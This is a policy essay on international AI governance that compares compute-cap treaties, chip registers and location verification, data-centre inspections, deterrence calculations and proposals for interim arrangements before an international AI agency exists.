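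A developer that needs a licence to train depends on an official to decide its application. If the treaty gives that job to an agency that can't yet do it, the dispute over the invented treaty's licence clause arises. A national office avoids this problem, but companies may move to the state with the least demanding licensing process, as the seabed tribunal feared miners would. Some engineers propose that several governments approve each large training run with cryptographic signatures, without which the chips wouldn't start. Ansari calls this idea speculative and says no prototype exists.

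Somebody has to decide when a pause on demand starts and when it ends, and the end will probably be more disputed. The American order of June 2026 showed that a government can get a company to switch off a model quickly, and a government could presumably stop a training run just as fast. But a pause in one country gives developers elsewhere time to catch up, so governments will be reluctant to pause alone.

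*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would combine built-in chip limits, chip tracking and export controls to stop every training run above a threshold. It doesn't assume that the technology or the institutions are ready. A joint pause could begin with much less. Governments could agree on a trigger in advance or vote by video call, and each could then stop its own companies. They would still have to decide whether one state could veto a pause, a question the United States and the Soviet Union failed to settle in their 1946 talks on atomic energy.

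Agreeing to switch off AI chips may be harder for states than actually doing it. Koopmanschap and Barten note that if states keep their chips in monitored sites, each site's operator can cut the power to all the chips there from a single point. Remote off-switches inside the chips could be even faster. Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist these switches, because the ability to disable the chips would lie with a few producing states, above all the United States.

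An inspection rule needs an inspector who knows what to test for. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, already tests models before release by agreement with developers. A foreign government would want proof that the inspectors had tested the same model the company uses. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggested running the tests in a protected part of the chip that accepts only code both sides have approved and reveals neither side's secrets. They doubted that existing chips could withstand attacks by a determined state, and they thought the science of testing models was still at an early stage. An international body could make the results more credible abroad, but it would use the same imperfect tests.

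A developer cannot enforce a limit on dangerous access until someone lists which abilities are dangerous and who may use them. A national regulator can write that list, but a customer refused by one company can try another abroad or download an open-weight model, which anyone can copy and run and nobody can recall after its release. A list shared between countries would close off some foreign suppliers. Governments could agree on one without founding a large agency, as they have for arms and sensitive technology under the Wassenaar Arrangement, which leaves each member to issue its own licences.

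Rules on shared access depend most on an international body, because someone has to decide which states get how much, on what terms and who pays. One government can offer access to its friends, but users abroad can lose access quickly, as happened in June 2026. States that want a say in these decisions need a forum where they have a vote.

In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) described such a body, the Frontier AI Collaborative, which would be a partnership of governments and companies. They expected it to have trouble spreading useful systems widely, because the same systems might also be dangerous. A body that both shares and limits access would face that conflict in almost every decision. They also warned that access alone may do little for societies without good internet connections, computing power or training. The International Seabed Authority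 has existed since 1994, and its members still haven't agreed how to share any proceeds from seabed mining, so a sharing rule could be unusable for years after its agency opens.

### What could inspectors use in 2026?

To check compliance with a training cap, an outside body has to know where the chips are and what they are computing. In April 2026, Ansari sorted twenty hardware methods by readiness and found that most of those a treaty would need were among the least developed. The main exception was in-person inspection.

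Data-centre inspection requires no new technology. Inspectors count the chips, read a sample of serial numbers and compare them with the owner's records. Scher and Thiergart thought that inspections could begin immediately if governments let the inspectors in, and that generous access could often substitute for technology that isn't ready.

But inspectors can be fooled. In a 2026 indictment, American prosecutors alleged that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro had smuggled servers to China and replaced them with dummies bearing copied labels and serial numbers. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), one of the accused also posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. The paper recommends that inspectors check that equipment works and look for signs of tampering on the labels.

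Inspectors also need to know how many chips should be in the building. They could check this in a *chip register*, which would list every advanced chip with its serial number, owner and location. Ansari thought a register needed some engineering work but no fundamental research. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that the Bureau of Industry and Security, the American export control office, set one up. The bureau could then pick chips at random and give their owners 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby American embassy or consulate. An owner who had already sold the chips to a banned buyer would miss the deadline. Honest owners would lose little, since data centres already replace faulty chips, at a rate of about 0.45 per cent a year in one study of 1,056 chips.

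Location checks could make some of these visits unnecessary. A trusted server sends a coded message to the chip and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within one thousandth of a second proves that the chip is less than 150 kilometres from the server. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million and the servers between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. The method can't track a chip in a warehouse or on a ship, and someone who took control of a server could fake the result.

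The American chip industry has given conflicting accounts of whether such tracking is practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements in a bill before Congress "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview in which Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him the company could do it. He said they had put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. But Avellar and Grunewald report that Nvidia has confirmed it is developing location software of this kind, which makes his account easier to believe.

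The bill, the Chip Security Act, was not yet law in early December 2026, but congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, as Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The version that a House committee passed in March gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a tracking method, which could be location checks or inspections. Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal experience, sensibly objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the text mentions "periodic" inspections, and an owner who knows the date can move things before the inspectors arrive.

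A more basic limitation for a treaty is that the bill covers only chips that go abroad. It would help Washington track chips in other countries but give other governments no information about the clusters inside the United States. China is unlikely to accept a training cap on those terms. Reciprocal inspections could correct this. Two governments could arrange them between themselves, but a larger group would probably want a common inspectorate.

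None of these methods shows what a chip is computing. Scher and Thiergart propose that each data centre account for its chip-hours. Inspectors would rerun a sample of the declared work on computers that both sides trust, and the owner would have to show that too few unexplained hours remained for a banned run. The trusted computers, among other things, had yet to be built. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds that the share of the world's relevant chips being monitored limits how well such methods work.

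*On-chip metering* would be more direct, because the chip itself would count its operations and either report the total or stop at a limit. The H100 already has counters, but Nvidia built them for debugging and they are accessible to the chip's own control software, so a dishonest owner might alter them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough of them to be in use. A cap that began in 2026 would therefore have to work without them until the early 2030s.

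Ansari warns governments against passing laws that rely on methods like these as if they already existed, because nobody could enforce such laws and regulators would lose credibility. The warning is fair for a rule that requires a meter in every chip, but it applies much less to the cap, which a developer can follow using a spreadsheet. Ansari also thinks that waiting for an ideal treaty before governing AI at all would leave a dangerous gap.

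Inspectors can visit only the sites they know about. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably spot data centres above about 10 megawatts (enough for roughly 10,000 H100s), mainly by their cooling equipment. At 1,000 chips, the cooling looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. These limits apply only if the owner isn't trying to hide the site. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips in its data to an owner, and Koopmanschap and Barten think a more thorough search would still leave around a million unaccounted for.

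### Who lowers the cap?

A cap on training compute needs somebody who can change it. Suppose that algorithms become three times as efficient every year. A model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take a ninth as much, about 1.1 × 10²⁵, in two years. A company could then train an equally capable model while staying well below a fixed cap of 10²⁶.

Three times a year is a fairly cautious assumption. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that found gains of two to six times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate of six times, and about nine times for models at the frontier, with a range from three to forty. The table applies some of these rates to the same model. It also shows how long the model would take on 10,000 chips of the speed assumed earlier, about the smallest site that satellites reliably find.

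| Efficiency gain per year | Training compute needed after two years | Time on 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ FLOP | 289 days |
| 2 times | 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 72 days |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 32 days |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 8 days |
| 9 times | 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 4 days |

Even the slower rates would let a small, hard-to-find site finish in weeks a run that would now take it most of a year. Lowering the cap would make that run illegal again but wouldn't make the site easier to find.

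A steady yearly rate is a simplification. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that efficiency gains are much larger for big models than for small ones. It also attributes most of the measured progress, on a logarithmic scale, to a single change, the move from an older network design to the Transformer, which underlies today's language models. If progress comes in jumps like that, a cap could work well for several years and then lose most of its effect within a single year.

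The compute used for the largest models has been growing about fivefold a year. A fixed cap would therefore fall further below what companies want to use, and they would probably press to raise it. But the cap would also become less effective at preventing the models that worried its drafters, which would be a reason to lower it.

Drafters could write automatic cuts to the compute cap into the treaty, so that nobody would have to decide on each one. But if the treaty divided the cap by three each year and algorithms became nine times as efficient each year, the cap would be nine times too high after two years. If efficiency only doubled each year, the cap would be more than twice as strict as intended. Al Ramiah and colleagues prefer a panel of experts that meets regularly and lowers the threshold when a model reaches a given test score with less compute than before. They point to the EU,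 where the Commission can change the AI Act's threshold without full parliamentary approval.

Such a panel could be small and would need no inspectors, but the parties would have to either give it the power to change their obligations or keep the final decision themselves. In the meantime, each government could lower its own cap, though it would be holding back its own companies and hoping that other governments followed.

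Changing the level of a compute cap would block only some of the ways around it. Ansari notes that fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original training compute, and that developers can also improve results by using more compute each time the model answers. A cap on training compute would have to be extremely low to catch fine-tuning, and it wouldn't limit the compute used to answer.

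## Should an AI agreement start with the rule or with the body?

Most published plans for an international AI agreement begin with limits that national authorities can apply and add an international agency later. Planners choose this order because companies can train several generations of models in the time it takes to open an agency. But the United States and China are unlikely to restrain their own developers for long if neither can check on the other. Drafters therefore have to decide what happens after the limits start and before inspectors arrive, and most of the plans leave much of this open.

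### Why build the body first?

The main reason is distrust. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to stop the development of AI far smarter than humans. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), they estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, they think another developer would catch up with the most advanced AI within a couple of years. They also expect each government to assume the other is hiding chips, whatever it declares.

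The history of nuclear testing partly supports this argument. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year as part of a complete test ban, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections mattered because seismometers could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. According to War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative*, neither number came from a technical expert, and each reflected how much doubt a government would accept. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that summer left out underground tests. An AI treaty written before governments agree on inspections might likewise regulate only what outsiders can already observe.

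But a supporter of starting with the rule could cite the same treaty. It took effect that October without an agency, and the three governments that negotiated it stopped testing in the atmosphere. Inspectors also help only if both rivals would prefer mutual restraint. War on the Rocks considers a more modest deal in which the United States and China would declare their large training runs and let each other monitor them. Even that would not appeal to a government that expected a short lead in AI to become permanent.

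A common body could also settle what the rule means. Suppose a company uses 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP on the main training pass and then 4 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning. It has broken a cap of 10²⁶ if both count, but not if only the first does. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) note in *International Agreements on AI Safety* that researchers disagree about whether to count both. If two countries count differently, the company has a good reason to train its next model in the more lenient one.

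The same problem can arise within one country. In June 2026 a former White House staffer complained in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that the US government had in effect begun licensing frontier models before anyone, even officials, knew what a company had to do to get a licence. He expected the government to refuse every request until a standard existed. That was too pessimistic, at least for Anthropic. The Commerce Department lifted its restrictions on Fable 5 on 30 June after the company changed the model's safeguards, according to Mint's *America should not imprison frontier AI*. But the Mint article also describes a government that seemed to be making up its rules as it went along, which was roughly his complaint.

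Some duties can't work until the groundwork is done. In a critique of OpenAI's policy blueprint for the United States, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) describes the blueprint's apparent list of obligations as "really a sequence with unstated prerequisites". Its examples include evaluations of severe risks and comparable transparency reports. A law can require every company to publish a report tomorrow, but nobody can compare the reports until the companies use the same tests and format.

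States without frontier developers have their own reason to want a body first, since it would give them a say before any rules bind them. In *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, a paper for the Geneva foundation ICT4Peace, Stauffacher (2026) cites a 2024 UN finding that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, belonged to none of the main international AI governance initiatives. He thinks most nations will reject limits that look like an attempt by the leading countries to keep others from catching up.

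This is a strong argument for giving those states a vote, but a weaker one for delaying the rules until an agency is working. Those states could have a say in the negotiations or at a conference of the parties. A working agency also doesn't guarantee them much. The International Atomic Energy Agency was already operating when the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect, and as Stauffacher acknowledges, much of the Global South thinks the treaty's promise to share peaceful nuclear technology was never properly kept.

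### Why start with the rule?

Agencies are slow to build. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, favours an international AI agency but warns that it and the related institutions may take "years or decades" to build. Meanwhile, what the rule is meant to control becomes harder to control.

A company that must pay for computers whether or not it may use them will fight a cap much harder than one that hasn't ordered them yet. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article that draws on press reports of Anthropic's draft prospectus, puts the company's commitments to computing infrastructure at $518 billion or more over the next decade. About 80 per cent of that, or some $414 billion, is reportedly non-cancellable.

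Chips also spread, and better algorithms let developers use fewer of them. If efficiency triples every year, the rate Scher and colleagues use, an inspectorate that opened four years later would have to find sites of about 120 chips instead of 10,000. They also warn that once somebody has trained a dangerous model, a limit on training is no longer enough, because governments must then control who runs it.

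A cap adopted today would not stop algorithms from improving. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban some AI research, and check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers. They think this is feasible because only thousands, or perhaps tens of thousands, of people have the necessary skills. But a research ban is far more intrusive than a cap, and a government that accepted one without any outside check on its rivals would be trusting them a great deal. The argument from speed therefore favours an early cap, but it also means that inspectors will be needed sooner to support it.

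National regulators can act before an international body is working. Scholefield and colleagues think governments could already require security and governance audits of AI developers, and make cloud companies identify their customers and report how much computation each one uses. But national offices can be fragile too, and one that exists on paper may have nobody available to answer developers. The Hyperdimensional author wrote that officials had dismissed the new head of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American government's model-testing office, within days of hiring him, and that its staff had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the crisis over Anthropic's models.

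States that start with the rule also have to settle its content themselves, and proposals for the limit vary widely. Scholefield and colleagues cite a proposed limit of 10²¹ FLOP, while Stauffacher suggests 10²⁶ to 10²⁷. By Belfield's figures, the lowest of these is half the compute OpenAI used for GPT-2 in 2019, and the highest is fifty times what it used for GPT-4. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that a treaty could leave such numbers out, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty left the details of inspections to later agreements between each country and the atomic agency. That approach is good for inspections but would be poor for the limit, since developers can't stay below a limit that nobody has set.

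In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, the American policy researchers Fist, Khan and colleagues propose building the means of enforcement before deciding on any limit. They aren't sure that slowing AI would do more good than harm. They want the US government to hire experts, learn how far companies have automated their own research, and fund technology that lets countries that distrust each other verify an agreement. If automation then passed a danger threshold, the government would push companies to move resources from the riskiest research to safer work. This plan gives up little if the danger turns out to be small, but if the danger comes early, companies will face no limit until the preparations are ready.

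Whether the rule or the body comes first may depend on events as much as on anyone's plan. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that rapid progress towards global rules may become politically possible only in a crisis. Frightened governments could sign a one-page ban in a week, but they could not train inspectors that quickly. They would probably use a text that had already been drafted, so it matters whether somebody has worked out beforehand how that text would operate without an agency.

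### How likely must detection be?

A simple calculation shows why enforcement matters to both sides of this argument. Suppose that a developer looks only at money and is deciding whether to exceed a training cap. Let G be what it would gain from the run, F the penalty, and p the probability that a regulator catches it and collects. The developer complies if

p × F ≥ G, and therefore if p ≥ G / F.

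A company with an annual turnover of $40 billion would face a maximum fine of $1.2 billion at 3 per cent, the rate in the EU's AI Act. If the run is worth $1 billion to the company, the regulator must have at least an 83 per cent chance of detecting the violation for the fine to deter it. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Lowest detection rate that deters |
|---|---|
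| None | 83% |
| The run is worth $1.5 billion | No rate is high enough |
| The fine comes three years later, and the company discounts future costs by 10% a year | No rate is high enough |
| The fine is 10% of turnover, or $4 billion | 25% |
| A regulator that catches the company also takes away the whole gain | 45% |
| Getting caught also costs $8.8 billion in lost profits from a closed market | 10% |

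The third row is a concern for an agreement whose body is unfinished. A three-year delay reduces the fine to about $900 million in today's money, which is less than the gain, so the company would go ahead even if it were certain to be caught. One solution, shown in the fifth row, is to let the regulator order the company to delete the model before it earns anything. The company then keeps the $1 billion only if it escapes detection, and the required rate falls to G / (G + F).

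The formula leaves out several factors. A company that hides a training run may lose customers and staff. Its executives may also fear prison, whereas a fine falls on the shareholders. Belfield proposes letting governments deny large stocks of advanced chips to developers that don't submit to oversight, which might be worse than any fine for a frontier developer. But a company that believes the first very capable model will dominate the market could value the run at hundreds of billions of dollars, and a government that secretly sponsors the run won't fine its own developer.

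The cap is binding no matter how low the odds of detection are. Detection doesn't always require an international agency, because an employee, a cloud company or a national inspector can expose a run in their own country. The calculation favours an international inspectorate mainly for runs that other governments can't see and the host government doesn't want to find.

### How do actual proposals order the steps?

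Belfield's plan starts with national law. Companies would first notify their government of planned frontier training runs, later submit risk assessments, and eventually need approval. An International AI Agency would grow out of cooperation between *AI safety institutes*, the government bodies that test advanced models. Under a separate chips agreement, only countries whose national rules the agency had certified could import the most advanced chips. A joint project between the United States, its allies and companies would train frontier models itself. If the agency were late, the national duties would carry on, but nobody could certify countries, so the strongest incentive to join would be missing. The plan also assumes that AI progress will keep depending on huge amounts of computation, and Belfield accepts that it would be much less compelling if that changed.

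Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty, under which developers may proceed with a model unless testers find an unacceptable risk. Safety institutes would set the threshold and examine models during development, accredited private firms could audit developers' security and management, and states would have to enforce any pause. An international inspectorate might reduce suspicion between states, but the treaty does not depend on one.

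That makes the proposal quick to start, but there are two complications. The institutes have to agree on a threshold before the duty has any content, so the treaty needs at least a working committee. They would also have to accept one another's results, because an institute may be able to test in depth only the models made by developers in its own country. Britain and the United States have tested models together, but China would be less inclined to trust an American assurance that an American model is safe, and the treaty's designers think it needs both the United States and China.

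Scher and colleagues propose much stricter limits. Their agreement would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, which several existing models exceeded, and require approval for runs above 10²². Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. The United States and China would lead an executive council, and a technical body would coordinate the checks. Intelligence agencies and police would find the existing chips, and inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to them. Scher and colleagues see no political will for this yet, so they suggest building up to it through transparency and confidence-building measures.

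Although the draft agreement is strict, it depends less on a new agency than one might expect, because the two main rivals would do much of the checking themselves. If the technical body were late, a company could still obey the ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. But a run of 10²³ FLOP needs approval, which the coalition might not yet be able to give.

Stauffacher wants a narrow binding core for extreme risks, such as the loss of human control over AI and its use to make biological weapons. It would cover only models that exceed a high compute threshold and show much greater abilities than earlier models. States would negotiate these limits together with funded access to computing and open models, and the UN's scientific panel would regularly review the threshold. Common formats for tests and incident reports could start "without waiting" for the treaty. Stauffacher is more specific about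 who reviews the threshold than about who visits the data centres. Linking the limits to funded access might win over poorer states, but it also gives them grounds to hold back on the limits if the money arrives late.

Finke deals most directly with a body set up after the rules take effect, though the paper is mainly about how limits should end. A compute limit would apply from the start, and the parties would have five years to establish an organisation that proposes the conditions for relaxing it. If they could not agree on those conditions in time, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. The usual model for such staged treaties is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which began with research and left binding limits for later. Finke puts the limit first because AI moves too fast for a stage without limits.

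| Proposal | What starts the duties | Who checks at first | What a late body would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield | National laws | National regulators and safety institutes | National duties continue, but nobody certifies countries for chip imports |
| Scholefield and colleagues | The treaty, once the institutes set a threshold | Safety institutes and accredited auditors | Little change, since the inspectorate is optional |
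| Scher and colleagues | The agreement, after smaller steps | Intelligence agencies, police and on-site inspectors | The ban can hold, but medium-sized runs may have nobody to approve them |
| Stauffacher | A binding treaty that includes access | No inspector named | The threshold goes out of date while voluntary work continues |
| Finke | Entry into the agreement | Mostly left to other work on verification | Extension by two years, or the end of the limit |

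Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, maintain that governments can constrain the development and release of frontier AI in ways that others can verify, report and independently audit. Their claim answers people who think AI limits can't be checked, but it is compatible with starting with either the rule or the body, because a limit can be checkable in principle for years before anyone has the staff to check it.

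### What could cover the interval?

With provisional application, both the cap and a duty to report large runs could take effect on the day of signature. Each signatory would have to say which law or licence condition it would use to hold its own developers to the cap. The main danger is that a state could leave suddenly. Finke recommends four months' notice for leaving an AI agreement, partly because the fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build. Drafters could require the same notice from a state that wants to end its provisional application of the cap.

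A *preparatory commission* for AI could decide how to count reinforcement learning, write the reporting forms, train inspectors and make trial visits to data centres. It could also keep a list of large training runs, as the seabed commission registered early explorers before the Authority existed. Belfield's path to an agency already includes much of this, starting with joint model tests and ending with trial inspections. The chemical weapons commission had four years, which would be too long for AI, so states would do well to set up an AI commission while still negotiating.

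A *standstill* freezes an activity until the institution is ready. States could agree that nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP until the agency can issue licences. A fixed number works better than "the largest run so far", because companies often keep their training computation secret. Developers below the limit could keep scaling up until they reached it, but the leaders could not, so the United States would probably give up the most at first. Companies could also stockpile chips for the day the freeze ends. Finke raises a similar objection to fixed expiry dates, which also give lobbyists a clear target.

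The parties would need a default rule in case the agency missed its deadline. They could treat every application as refused, treat every application as granted, or let national regulators decide under criteria in the treaty. Any of these defaults would give somebody a reason to stall. Countries that are behind in AI would gain from an agency that never opens if applications were refused by default, while the leading developers would gain if they were granted. Letting national regulators decide would weaken both motives, but it would also reward the country with the most lenient regulator. The drafters should at least state plainly which outcome they want, since the seabed treaty's two-year rule left lawyers arguing over whether the Council had to approve a pending application after the deadline or only consider it.

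Under Finke's proposal, the limit ends after five years unless the parties agree otherwise. This default favours developers, because a government that wants the limit to end only has to withhold its agreement. The parties could instead keep the limit in place until they agree on how to relax it. Finke finds that an agreement with no exit conditions would leave states too little control, which would discourage some from joining. A reasonable compromise might be to continue the limit but give states a right to withdraw, so that a government that wanted out would have to leave openly.

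National regulators would enforce common terms, without a central enforcer, for as long as necessary. Stauffacher bases this model on how banks were regulated after the 2008 financial crisis. Governments agreed on stricter standards for the few banks whose failure could endanger the world's financial system, and used both numbers and judgment to choose those banks. National supervisors apply the standards. For AI, countries would need a common threshold, a common way of counting, a minimum penalty and an exchange of records between regulators.

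Banking also shows that countries can delay rules they have agreed on. The EU has twice postponed part of the newer international rules on trading risk, partly because American regulators were late in adopting them and it didn't want to put its own banks at a disadvantage. AI developers would also complain of being put at a disadvantage, probably sooner than banks did. The method should work best among allies that already trust one another's regulators.

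These devices can be combined. In the invented treaty with a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, the sequence might run as follows:

1. On signature, every state applies the cap provisionally and names the domestic law that enforces it.
2. On the same day, a preparatory commission starts to collect reports of large runs and publishes a single counting method within three months.
3. No state may license a run above the cap for eighteen months.
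4. If the agency still can't issue licences after that, national regulators may do so under the treaty's criteria. They must notify the other parties sixty days before a run starts, and a majority can object.

The last step is the hardest to get right. It needs a vote, and the parties would have to accept that a majority could delay one of their companies. But they could hold that vote without an agency, inspectors or a building.

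### What are governments building now?

The UN has created two bodies for AI, and neither can give orders to developers. In August 2025 the General Assembly established an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with the Dialogue's first session planned for 6 and 7 July 2026 in Geneva. According to UN Today, a binding global regime was not imminent, and major powers might more realistically agree on thresholds, testing standards and ways to report incidents.

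The panel's 40 experts are to publish an annual summary of the evidence. The Assembly told them to inform policy without prescribing it, and limited their work to non-military AI. If they reviewed a treaty's compute threshold, as Stauffacher suggests, the parties would therefore have to decide what legal effect the review had, or give the panel a new mandate. Either way, a military training run would be outside its remit.

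China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a separate World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July 2025, and governments signed an agreement to create it in July 2026. China has presented it mainly as a way to coordinate policy and standards and help developing countries use AI. These tasks are useful and may appeal to the states that Stauffacher worries about, but they don't include licensing or inspecting frontier developers.

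In September 2026, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two governments had also agreed to hold regular discussions and set up a channel for AI incidents. Such a channel could pass on a warning within hours, which no treaty body could do today, but it doesn't limit what either country's companies may train. Still, Scher and colleagues want these two governments to lead their proposed coalition, and the two could agree on mutual inspections without waiting for a world organisation.

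The joint call on AI by 21 countries and the European Commission, also in September 2026, has only political weight. Governments that endorse such a call can pass laws to carry it out, but developers can ignore it without breaking any rule.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons already has inspectors, relevant expertise and 193 member states. In March 2026 it published a report on how AI could make chemical weapons easier to design. But Sofi (2026) points out in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes* that the organisation can't make a company in San Francisco hand over its safety tests or consult anyone before releasing a model. Its member states must already punish people who make chemical weapons or help others to do so, but they have not given it any authority over the testing of AI models, and its existing staff and laboratories can't make up for that.
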